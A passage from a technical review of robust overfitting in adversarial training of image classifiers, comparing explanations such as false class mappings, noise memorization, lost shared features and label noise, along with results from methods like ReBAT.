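| Training radius after the cut | Best AutoAttack accuracy | Final AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy at best checkpoint |
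|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 83.50% |
| 10/255 | 50.89% | 46.13% | 80.66% |
| 12/255 | 50.99% | 47.66% | 78.17% |
| 14/255 | 50.28% | 48.53% | 73.92% |
| 16/255 | 49.58% | 48.53% | 69.51% |

The decline in robust accuracy shrank from 6.06 points to 1.05 while the best robust accuracy hardly changed, so a lower peak cannot explain the smaller decline. Strengthening the attack after the cut reduces overfitting but also lowers clean accuracy considerably. However, a stronger attack makes the training images harder to fit in every respect, so this result does not show that non-robust features in particular cause the overfitting.

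In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted such features deliberately. Starting from the checkpoint at epoch 100, they trained for ten more epochs on images altered by at most 4/255 in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss, with random noise of the same size as a control. Stronger planted features led to a larger fall in test robustness when the learning rate was cut, and the effect was much weaker without a cut. This is causal evidence that non-robust features in the training data do more damage once the learning rate is low. But a change that lowers the loss must favour the correct label, so the planted features were dog patterns in dog images, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that cat patterns in dog images do the damage.

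### Signs of the false mapping

Four further tests compare checkpoints from the same kinds of run. They can show that something like a false mapping accompanies overfitting, but not that it causes overfitting.

Wang and colleagues collected adversarial training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a learning rate cut, the network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly after epoch 150, but with a cut it classified most of them correctly. After the cut, training could evidently fit perturbed images that the network had misclassified before. A network that memorized each image as a whole would produce the same result.

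They also ran the comparison in reverse, attacking test images against later checkpoints and giving the perturbed images to the network from epoch 60. As overfitting progressed, the earlier network assigned fewer of these images to the class that the later network had chosen. The shortcut would explain this, since an image of a cat no longer needs any dog patterns for the later network to classify it as a dog. But the same result would be expected if the perturbations exploited blind spots specific to the later weights, like the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues describe.

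A more specific prediction is that if many training dogs pass for cats before the cut, many test cats should start to pass for dogs after it. Wang and colleagues compared the first rate with the increase in the second across pairs of classes. The correlation grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. This result is hard to explain by random-label memorization alone, but similarity between classes is a possible confounder. Attacks easily make similar animals pass for each other, so any general loss of robustness would add errors in both directions. The run without a cut doesn't rule this out, because its test errors changed little, so there was almost no increase to correlate.

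The last sign is symmetry in the confusion matrix, a table of how often attacks turn each class into each other class. Before the cut, attacks turned some classes into others much more often than the reverse. Afterwards, the rates in the two directions became similar, as expected if false mappings also make the reverse attacks possible. The spectral norm of the difference between the matrix and its transpose, a measure of asymmetry, fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 after epoch 200. Wang and colleagues report that the matrix became symmetric immediately after the cut, whereas robust accuracy declined over many epochs. Part of the symmetry may therefore have another cause, since weight fluctuations at a high learning rate could bias the model towards certain classes at any given checkpoint, and a cut would reduce those fluctuations at once.

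### The sudden cut or the low rate?

Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that overfitting also occurs on schedules with no sudden cut in the learning rate. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with linear and cosine schedules, robust test accuracy fell after about epoch 130, and the same class patterns appeared in the errors. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that a cosine schedule changed how long test robustness stayed level but did not prevent the decline.

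A run can overfit without a cut if its learning rate is already low, as the SVHN runs that started at 0.01 did. Similarly, in the ImageNet experiments of Rice and colleagues, the ℓ∞ model gradually got worse as they continued training at 0.001 without further decay. The ℓ2 model had already levelled off at 0.01, and it changed little until they lowered its rate to 0.001.

These results suggest that the low learning rate causes the decline and that the sudden cut mainly affects when it starts. They also weaken the idea that the cut breaks a balance, because the SVHN network overfitted without first training at a high rate and so had no earlier balance to break. The results are still consistent with the explanation's claim that a trainer with a low learning rate can fit perturbed images that a trainer with a high rate cannot.

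A low learning rate takes time to reduce test robustness. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) describes a schedule that prevented overfitting on CIFAR-10 by halving the learning rate every epoch after the 75th. The rates in the later epochs add up to no more than one epoch at the original rate, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. Fifty epochs at a tenth of the original rate would add up to five epochs at the original rate. The halving schedule passes through the harmful range too quickly for the weights to change much, which makes it a form of early stopping.

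The loss function also matters. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a learning rate schedule with one smooth rise and fall still led to overfitting with the cross-entropy loss. The same schedule with a rescaled squared loss largely avoided it, so a low learning rate is not enough by itself to cause overfitting.

### ReBAT as a test of the explanation

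If overfitting comes from a trainer that has grown too strong for the attacker, weakening the trainer should prevent it. Wang and colleagues built a method called ReBAT on this idea. For the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it divides the learning rate by 1.5 at each cut instead of by 10. It also keeps a weight average and penalizes the current network for disagreeing with it:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL(current network's output ‖ weight average's output)

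KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues tested the weight-averaged model and compared it with plain PGD training over 200 epochs, or 100 for Tiny-ImageNet. They chose each "best" checkpoint by its accuracy under 20-step PGD on validation images, so the final checkpoint can score slightly higher under AutoAttack than the "best" one.

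| Dataset and network | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | ReBAT, best | ReBAT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers, wide | 51.94% | 45.87% | 54.78% | 54.80% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 24.84% | 19.80% | 27.60% | 27.29% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 18 layers | 17.29% | 14.19% | 20.54% | 19.79% |

With ReBAT, the decline in test robustness almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 and became small on the other two datasets. ReBAT also fitted the training set less closely. On CIFAR-10, its final robust training accuracy was about 65%, compared with more than 80% for PGD training, and the robust generalization gap shrank from about 35 points to about 9. Its final clean accuracy was 81.91%, against 84.67% for PGD training.

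An outside group obtained a similar result. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, report AutoAttack accuracies for ReBAT of 50.72% at the best checkpoint and 50.70% at the end. These are slightly lower than the original figures, but accuracy again holds steady. Wang and Liu describe ReBAT as halving the learning rate at each cut, which may explain some of the difference.

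Wang and colleagues also trained for 500 epochs, combining ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500. With CutMix and weight averaging but without the rest of ReBAT, it rose only from 49.59% to 49.70%. Longer training can help once overfitting is limited, but the 500-epoch result is only 0.1 points above ReBAT's 200-epoch result without CutMix.

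How far robustness falls depends mostly on the size of the cut. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the weight average, dividing the learning rate by 10 lowered AutoAttack accuracy from a best of 49.89% to 43.83% at the end of training. Dividing by 4 lowered it from 50.38% to 46.95%, dividing by 1.5 from 50.81% to 50.58%, and dividing by 1.3 from 50.80% to 50.75%. Adding the penalty at a factor of 1.5 raised the final accuracy by 0.64 points. At a factor of 10, a much stronger penalty reduced the decline to 1.58 points, so the penalty does help when the rate is low.

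Two cuts by a factor of 1.5 lower a learning rate of 0.1 only to about 0.044, so ReBAT avoids overfitting largely by never reaching a low rate. With a single set of weights, this would reduce robustness, since Rice and colleagues found that cutting only to 0.05 made the best checkpoint worse. ReBAT's weight averaging probably recovers that loss by smoothing out the fluctuations from the high rate. ReBAT's success is strong evidence that the low rate matters, but we would expect the same success if the low rate reduced robustness in some way other than through false mappings. Wang and colleagues did find that the link between opposite class errors stayed weak under ReBAT, though this might be true of any method that prevents overfitting.

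### Other explanations and later evidence

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also treats adversarial training as a game but attributes the problem to the attacker's objective. PGD maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. For example, one perturbation might leave the correct class with a probability of 0.3 and spread the rest evenly over nine other classes. The loss is 1.20, but the answer is still correct because each of the other classes gets only about 0.08. Another perturbation might give the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The loss is then only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximizes the loss would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

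Because BETA did not overfit, the thesis concludes that robust overfitting is an artifact of this mismatch. But the mismatch exists at every learning rate, so it doesn't explain why test robustness starts to decline when the rate is cut.

Wei and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, propose that the network forgets useful robust features rather than learning something false. Some of these features belong to several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They help separate vehicles from animals, but a wheel on a car also raises the score for "truck," which adds to the training loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by dropping such features.

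To measure this, Wei and colleagues compared how much each feature contributes to the scores of different classes on attacked test images. Their index of shared features rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end. At a radius of 16/255, it fell less, from 17.5 to 8.4. They attribute the milder overfitting at large radii to this smaller drop. The index tracks overfitting, as the class correlations do, but this does not show that losing shared features causes overfitting. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could stop using shared features such as wheels and learn false mappings in the same epochs.

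*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim about what the trainer can fit more than the claim about false mappings. It followed the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. Removing hard images after 100 epochs gave better test robustness than continuing with the full training set. Fitting the hard images therefore contributes to the fall in test robustness, whatever the network learns from them.

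*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* provides a sharper test of the class-to-class mapping. Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung trained 60 networks by six methods and identified the training images that every network misclassified at its most robust checkpoint. For an 18-layer architecture, there were 5,217 such images. When they gave these images random labels, the overfitting curve stayed about the same. A perturbed dog image with cat patterns might now be labeled "truck," which should weaken any specific mapping from cat patterns to the dog label. So overfitting does not seem to depend on that mapping, although networks could still learn other shortcuts by memorizing patterns under arbitrary labels.

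Lee and Chung propose instead that the network memorizes noise specific to individual images. They analyze a two-layer network that cannot represent the robust feature in some of its training images, even though those images have confident labels. To fit the labels, the network memorizes the images' noise, which eventually outweighs the robust features it has learned. The training attack in their analysis alters only the robust signal and never adds features of another class, so robust overfitting can arise without the false mapping that Wang and colleagues describe.

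## What does the network learn first, and what does it memorize later?

The two-layer analysis in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* builds on an earlier proof about the order in which a network learns, from Li and Li's *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2025). Li and Li wanted to explain why adversarial training often produces a network that classifies new clean images well and resists attacks on its training images, but fails on attacked new images. They studied how many parameters such a network needs, and then whether training produces one.

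### The cost of memorizing

Start with a classifier that is accurate on clean images but easy to fool, and draw a ball of radius ε around each training example. Li and Li define a new classifier from it:

f(x) = the training label yᵢ, if x lies within ε of training example xᵢ

f(x) = the original classifier's answer, everywhere else

No permitted attack on a training example can succeed, because the perturbed example stays inside the ball around that training example. Li and Li assume that examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so balls with different labels never overlap. A new clean image that falls inside a ball is also classified correctly, because no image of another class can be that close to the training example. Outside the balls, the new classifier is as accurate on clean images and as vulnerable to attack as the original classifier.

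A network can implement this with a small subnetwork for each training example. The subnetwork computes the distance from the input to that example, and two more units turn the distance into a yes or no. With N examples of D numbers each, this adds about N × D parameters, up to logarithmic factors. However, Li and Li prove that for some data distributions satisfying the same assumptions, the parameter count of a classifier that is robust on new data must grow exponentially with D.

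The memorizing classifier is small only by comparison. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million, more than ten times the number of parameters in a standard 18-layer network. Such networks still reach a robust training accuracy above 80%, so they must fit the training images in some way that needs fewer parameters. The exponential size requirement is also a worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs. Li and Li's experiments with networks of different sizes are also relevant to this capacity argument, but neither the experiments nor the parameter counts show which solution training will find.

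Li and Li looked for signs of these balls in real networks by measuring how steeply the loss changes around an image. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the loss around training images was flat within the training radius and steep outside it. This is weak evidence of memorization, since adversarial training penalizes steepness within the radius anyway. Stronger evidence comes from the trend over a CIFAR-10 run, where the loss within the radius became flatter around training images but steeper around test images.

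### A model with one signal and private noise

Li and Li study training on artificial data in which each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, which is a fixed direction multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) and by a size a. The other patches contain random noise that is perpendicular to the signal and drawn separately for each example. In a photograph, the signal might be a cat's whiskers and the noise might be the background.

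The network applies a set of filters to every patch, cubes the responses and adds them up. For a single filter, let s be its response to the clean signal and v its response to one example's noise, both counted as positive when they favour the correct label. If the attack can reduce the signal from a to a − ε, then

clean margin = s³ + v³

margin under attack = (s(1 − ε/a))³ + v³

An attack of size 9 on a signal of size 10 leaves only a tenth of the signal. After cubing, the signal contributes a thousandth as much to the margin as it would without the attack.

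The training loss gives weight 1 − λ to the clean example and λ to the attacked one. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(clean margin)), and let q be the same expression with the margin under attack. Both are 1/2 when the margin is zero and approach zero as the example becomes easy. Up to a common factor, one step of gradient descent changes the two responses by

change in s = s² · a² · [(1 − λ)p + λ(1 − ε/a)³q]

change in v = v² · (n²/N) · [(1 − λ)p + λq]

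where n is the length of the noise. These are simplified forms of Li and Li's equations, with one filter, one noise patch per example and no overlap between the noise of different examples. The division by N appears because every example contains the signal, but only one contains that particular noise.

### The three phases

The table shows the results of these rules for N = 20, λ = 0.9, signal and noise both of length 10, and an attack of size 9. Each entry is the number that multiplies s² or v² in a training step.

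| Stage | Multiplier for the signal | Multiplier for one example's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Start (both responses small) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Clean examples fitted (s = 2) | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Noise memorized (s = 2, v = 1.5) | 0.003 | 0.15 |

In the first phase, both responses start at about 0.1, and the response to the signal grows faster. Growth also speeds up, because each change is proportional to the square of the current response. The network soon classifies clean examples correctly.

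The signal then stalls. At s = 2 it adds 8 to the clean margin, so p is only 0.0003 and the clean examples barely affect the weights any more. The attacked examples are still unsolved, with a margin of 0.008 and q close to 1/2, but the attack cancels most of the signal in them, so they affect it a thousand times less than equally unsolved clean examples would. The signal's multiplier falls by a factor of about 100.

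In the third phase, the network memorizes noise. The attack in this model never alters the noise patches, so the noise multiplier has hardly changed. s would have to grow from 2 to 10 for the signal alone to give an attacked example a margin of 1. The noise gives the same margin when v grows from 0.1 to 1, which takes less than half as long. By then the network has also solved the attacked training examples, and s and v nearly stop growing.

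The outcome depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 examples instead of 20, the noise multiplier would be fifty times smaller, and the signal would reach 10 long before the noise reached 1. Li and Li's theorem covers a regime in which the noise dominates. It assumes that the attack leaves less than about 1/√d of the signal, where d is the number of values in a patch. For d = 100, this fraction is roughly the tenth used above. For d = 10,000, it is a hundredth, and the signal's contribution shrinks by a factor of a million.

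Li and Li prove that, after enough training in this regime, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. In the example, the signal still gives a new clean input a margin of about 8. Under attack, the signal contributes only 0.008, and the filters also respond to the new input's noise, in a direction unrelated to its label. A noise response of −0.3 would contribute −0.027, which outweighs the signal and makes the answer wrong.

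### A simulation with no robust solution

Li and Li also trained a small network on 20 examples of this kind for 100 steps. It reached 100% robust training accuracy and 98.5% clean test accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. The measured responses to signal and noise followed the three phases.

However, the stated settings give both the signal and the attack a size of 10, whereas the theorem requires the attack to be smaller than the signal. An attack of size 10 can erase the signal. Two test inputs with the same noise and opposite labels are exactly 20 apart, which violates the condition that the classes be more than 2ε apart. The attacker can turn both into the same input, with an empty signal patch, so any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. No classifier could therefore exceed 50% robust test accuracy on this data.

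The settings also mean that the network can fit the attacked training examples only by memorizing noise. The simulation therefore shows that a network can memorize noise in the predicted order, but not that it will do so when a robust solution exists. Repeating the run with an attack of size 9 would test that, but the noise would still have the same length as the signal, while the theory assumes that the signal is stronger.

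### How far the proof carries over

During training, Li and Li let the attack change only the signal patch, and only along the signal direction. This simplifies the proof, but it also prevents the attack from changing the noise that the network memorizes. An ordinary PGD attack could alter the noise patches too, which would make memorizing them a less reliable way to fit attacked examples.

Lee and Chung use the same restriction in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They argue that if training fails even in this idealized setting, the restriction cannot be to blame. That argument holds for testing, because a wider attack can only lower a finished network's measured robustness, but not for training, where a wider attack would produce a different network. Still, real networks fit most of their training images under unrestricted PGD, so some form of memorization evidently occurs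 without the restriction.

The proof also requires λ to be less than 1, which excludes standard PGD training, where the loss contains only attacked examples. The signal's early growth comes almost entirely from the clean examples. Without them, its starting multiplier in the table would be 0.05 instead of 5.0, and the noise would grow first. But real networks trained only on attacked images do become accurate on clean ones, so attacks on real images probably leave much more of the useful signal intact than the attack in this example does.

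The theorem describes the end of training at a constant learning rate. It explains how a large robust generalization gap can coexist with good clean accuracy, but not why test robustness starts to fall when the learning rate drops.

### When adversarial training learns robust features

In a similar model with a weaker attack, the same two researchers proved nearly the opposite result (Li and Li, 2024, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*). Each class in this model has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. Their simulation has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, with an attack of size 1.2.

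A feature's early growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths. That sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one, so ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust feature. The theorem shows that the resulting network is accurate on clean data and wrong on almost every attacked input.

Adversarial training starts the same way. In the simulation, the network first reached perfect clean test accuracy while its robust test accuracy was zero. At around epoch 150, the non-robust feature nearly stopped growing, and robust test accuracy began to rise. By then the attack, with a strength of 1.2, could wipe out a non-robust patch, which has a strength of 1. The robust patch keeps a strength of 0.8 under attack, or 0.512 after cubing, so the robust feature continues to grow. According to the 2024 theorem, robust test error ends up close to zero.

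The first phase may partly result from the attack used. This attack takes one step proportional to the gradient, so it is weak while the weights are small. FGSM uses the full radius from the start, which could suppress the non-robust feature sooner. Li and Li still saw the same overall contrast between ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. During training, they tested each network on images rebuilt to carry mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Ordinary training favoured the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed them and strengthened the robust ones.

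The two theorems differ most in how much useful signal remains after the attack. In the 2024 model, the robust feature is far larger than the attack, so the network can use it to fit attacked examples and has little left to memorize. In the 2025 model, the attack removes nearly all of the signal. Some real images could keep a usable signal under an attack of size 8/255, while others could lose it.

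### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) had already proved in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training can produce a robust network on data without patches. In their data model, each input combines a few directions from a large dictionary, and the label depends on which directions are present and their signs. After ordinary training, many neurons each contain one dictionary direction plus a "dense mixture," their term for tiny amounts of nearly all the others.

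Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 directions and a neuron's mixture has a weight of 0.01 on each. A clean input of length 1 might contain 25 of these directions, each with a strength of 0.2 and a random sign. The neuron's response to it is typically only about 0.01, because few directions are present and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can add a little of all 10,000 directions. The mixture has length 1, so a perturbation of length 0.2 along it produces a response of 0.2, twenty times as large.

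Allen-Zhu and Li prove that these mixtures build up even with unlimited training data. The resulting network is accurate on clean inputs but fails on nearly all attacked ones, so a shortage of examples cannot be the cause of the failure. When they continue training on adversarial examples from a one-step gradient attack, most of the mixtures disappear and the network becomes robust to every perturbation within the radius, including those the one-step attack would not find.

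The network's nonlinearity is essential here because it lets units filter out weak responses. In the same setting, a linear classifier cannot withstand ℓ2 attacks of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, while a network with suitable thresholds can withstand attacks approaching 1/√25 = 0.2.

On this account, adversarial training cleans up a small part of each existing feature, without discovering new features or discarding old ones. If so, a neuron's weights should point in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li found roughly this in two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the 34-layer network, robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%, while clean accuracy went from above 80% to above 65%.

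Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem assumes that adversarial training starts from a network that has finished ordinary training, whereas most experiments start from random weights. They expect a network trained adversarially from the start to avoid the mixtures instead of learning and then removing them. In the theorem, training ends with almost perfect robust test accuracy, so the result explains how networks gain robustness but not how they later lose it.

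### Does late training drop features that classes share?

Li and Li attribute the late damage in their theorems to memorized noise, whereas Wei and colleagues propose that the network forgets useful shared features.

Their index of shared features is higher when the network uses more of the same features for different classes. They calculate each feature's contribution to a class by multiplying the feature's activation by the weight connecting it to that class's score. They then average these contributions over the attacked test images of each class, compare every pair of classes by cosine similarity, and add up the positive values.

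This index also fell late in training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a different architecture, a vision transformer. At a radius of 2/255, where robust overfitting is barely visible, the best and last checkpoints hardly differed. Wei and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the correct class. For one car, the best checkpoint relied on the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the last relied mostly on the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

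The index uses attacked test images, so it could fall simply because attacks disrupt the network's features more. In a run with catastrophic overfitting, for example, the index dropped to 2.1 as robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a small linear model. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature shared with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score of a class is w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times the sum of its two shared features.

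When the correct class competes with a rival, the feature that both share cancels out. What remains is the correct class's own feature and the one it shares with the third class. The attack lowers each of these by ε and raises the matching feature of the rival by ε. Against the stronger of the two rivals, the expected margin is therefore

w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

The extra term σ/√π arises because the stronger rival is the one against which the shared feature happens to be weaker, and the smaller of two such random values averages σ/√π below the mean. Training maximizes this margin minus a penalty on large weights, so it sets w₂ to zero once the second bracket becomes negative. As the attack grows, training therefore drops shared features first. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it drops the shared feature at ε = 0.36, while the class's own feature remains useful up to ε = 0.5.

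A second theorem, that raising w₂ from zero towards w₁ always improves robust classification, holds only against one rival at a time, so it doesn't show that dropping the shared features is a mistake. Under attack at ε = 0.4, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases the chance of beating a given rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both, which a correct answer requires, from 66% to 57%. In this example, training drops the shared features at a radius where they do more harm than good. The model also describes only the final weights at each radius, so it cannot show a network learning shared features and later losing them.

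### Test images that lose robustness

Lee and Chung compared the best and last checkpoints image by image, using ten runs of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. With PGD training, 10.2% of test images withstood the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while 3.3% changed in the opposite direction. With TRADES, the figures were 7.3% and 3.7%. Late training therefore makes some images robust, but two to three times as many lose their robustness.

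Their analysis of a two-layer network predicts such losses. Its data model is similar to the one in Li and Li's 2025 paper, but memorization begins because the network cannot represent the robust feature in some training examples, even though enough of the signal survives the attack. Without such examples, the network's responses to noise stay small and its robust test error on ordinary examples approaches zero, but even a few of them keep that error near or above one half.

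The number of real training images that all 60 of their networks misclassified rose steeply with the radius. For the 18-layer network, it was 38 at 2/255, 642 at 4/255 and 5,217 at 8/255, which fits the mild overfitting at small radii. When they replaced up to 20% of the reliably learned images in a training set with these "unlearnable" ones, robust overfitting worsened as the share increased.

Across architectures, the number of unlearnable images does not by itself determine how far robustness falls. A wide 34-layer network had only 1,559 unlearnable images, less than a third as many as the 18-layer network. Yet in the PGD training runs of Wang and colleagues, a wide 34-layer network lost slightly more AutoAttack accuracy after its peak than the 18-layer one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires only a handful of unlearnable examples.

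### Why robust teachers can fail

Lee and Chung developed this theory to explain why, in adversarial distillation, a more robust teacher network often produces a less robust student network. The student trains on attacked images to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of fixed labels.

A strong teacher can harm the student by assigning high probability to the correct class on images that the student cannot learn robustly. Consider two classes and a student whose score for such an image is zero, so that it gives each class a probability of 1/2. If the teacher assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is −1/2. Training then keeps pushing the score up, and the student can raise it only by memorizing noise. If the teacher also assigns 1/2 to each class, the gradient is zero and training does not push the student to memorize.

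Lee and Chung measured a teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on the unlearnable images. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for equal probabilities. They compared two teachers across five distillation methods, with these average results for the students:

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Final AutoAttack accuracy | Fall in robust accuracy from its peak |
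|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The confident teacher was the more robust of the two, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.1%, compared with less than 58% for the other teacher. Across a larger set of published models, the teacher's entropy on these images correlated strongly with the student's final robustness, but the teacher's own robustness predicted it poorly.

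The teacher's effect also depended on the radius. At 8/255, the most uncertain of four teachers produced a student with 55.5% robust accuracy, and the most confident produced one with 41.9%. At 2/255, where almost no images were unlearnable, the students reached 80.2% and 79.5%.

These teachers differed in architecture and training data as well as in their treatment of unlearnable images, and a teacher that is uncertain about hard images may also give softer probabilities for many others. A comparison within one training run removes some of these differences. Lee and Chung trained an 18-layer network and used the best and last checkpoints from that run as teachers for new networks of the same design. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, while the last made it worse.

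Even this comparison changes the teacher's output on every image, so its result also fits Wei and colleagues' account. Softer labels let training keep shared features at larger radii in their linear model, and the index of shared features barely changed between the best and last checkpoints in their distillation experiment. Softening the labels of only the unlearnable images would help separate the two explanations.

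## Which training examples widen the gap, and how does the attack change during training?

Softening the labels of particular images makes sense only if those images widen the gap. Researchers disagree about whether the images responsible are those with a high loss under attack or those whose loss has become low. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) lists this as an apparent contradiction in the field. Another explanation for the gap is that the attack makes the original labels wrong.

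### Removing hard images

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) averaged each training image's adversarial loss over all epochs. They defined an image's difficulty as the share of training images with a lower average, counting ties as half. The hardest CIFAR-10 images look unusual or ambiguous, and a few are mislabeled.

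They then trained 18-layer networks on 10,000 images at a time. Robust test error rose late in training with random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, the networks did barely better than guessing on attacked test images, even with more epochs or a different optimizer.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found a robust accuracy of 8.68% after adversarial training on 10,000 hard images, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 39.56% after training on 10,000 easy ones. Ordinary training on the same sets gave clean accuracies of 77.60% and 78.46%, so without attacks a network can learn about as much from hard images as from easy ones.

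Removing hard images improved robustness only modestly in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Dropping the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while dropping the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Removing hard images also lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robust accuracy began to fall again once they had removed more than about 20% of the data, so some hard images are evidently still useful.

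Lee and colleagues also held out the 5,000 hardest images. A network trained on these images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while a network that never saw them scored about 0%. This fits the idea that networks memorize hard images, but choosing images that networks had failed on for much of training exaggerates the contrast.

Reducing the weight of hard images also helps. Liu and colleagues tested this in the 2021 version of their paper, using a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. They weighted each image by the probability that the network assigned to its correct label under attack. This raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.48% to 46.15%. With equal weights, mixing each label with the network's own past predictions raised it to 51.17%, which suggests that the targets matter more than the weights.

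Liu and colleagues also proved that hard examples do harm in a linear model. Their data come in groups, and group k has its two class means at a distance r_k from the ideal boundary. For a classifier trained on a single group,

robust test error = Σ p_k · Φ(r_k g − ε)

where p_k is the share of test examples in group k, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and g measures how closely the learned direction matches the ideal one. Training on an easier group gives a larger g. Suppose r is 3 for every test example, and g is 0.5 after training on hard examples and 0.8 after training on easy ones. Without an attack, the errors are 6.7% and 0.8%. At ε = 1 they are 30.9% and 8.1%, so the attack widens the difference from 6 points to 23. The theorem compares training only on hard examples with training only on easy ones, so it doesn't show that adding hard examples to easy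 ones does harm.

### Removing images with a low loss

Chaojian Yu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They sorted images by their current adversarial loss instead of an average over the run. Robust test accuracy still declined when they removed high-loss images shortly before overfitting would begin, but not when they removed low-loss images from the start of training.

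They then separated images that already had a low loss before the learning-rate cut from images whose loss became low afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting.

Discarding images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues also tried raising the loss of any image whose loss fell below a threshold. One version perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images, then computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights. The other scales each low loss up to the threshold, which gives these images larger gradients.

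The loss threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.5, which means a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%, for the correct class. An image can therefore count as "low-loss" even when the network gives the correct class a fairly low probability. For CIFAR-100 the threshold was 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%, which is less than twice the 1% expected from guessing. These methods therefore limit how closely the network fits many images, not just the easy ones.

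The results with multiplied losses also show that testing with PGD alone can mislead. Final accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.87%, compared with 44.43% for plain training, but under AutoAttack it was only 26.93%, compared with 42.08%. Accuracy fell only slightly from the best checkpoint in both tests, but the network was much less robust throughout. The version that perturbs the weights gives better evidence because it also improved accuracy under AutoAttack.

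### Changing the labels

Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this creates label noise. If a perturbation makes a dog image ambiguous enough that "dog" should have a probability of 0.9, a label that gives it a probability of 1 is slightly wrong. If the same happens to every image, they argue, the effect is like having at least 10% of the labels wrong.

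For an attack built from the true label probabilities, they prove a lower bound on this noise:

label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σ_min/L) − (ε²/4)σ_max − a sampling term

In this bound, q is the average true probability of the assigned labels before the attack, L limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and σ_min and σ_max bound its curvature. If every clean label is certain, q is 1 and the bound is no longer positive. The theorem therefore guarantees noise only when some clean images are already ambiguous, and it has little bearing on an ordinary photograph that still plainly shows a dog after a change of 8/255.

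Dong and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network and a radius of 16/255, then ran ordinary training on the perturbed images. This clearly led to overfitting. Training on clean images did not, and neither did training on images with enough Gaussian noise to produce a similar test error. Making images harder to recognize is therefore not enough to cause overfitting. The result is also consistent with other accounts in which the attack inserts misleading features.

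To correct the labels, they first trained a network adversarially, then used its probabilities in training a second one:

new label = λ · (first network's softened probabilities) + (1 − λ) · original label

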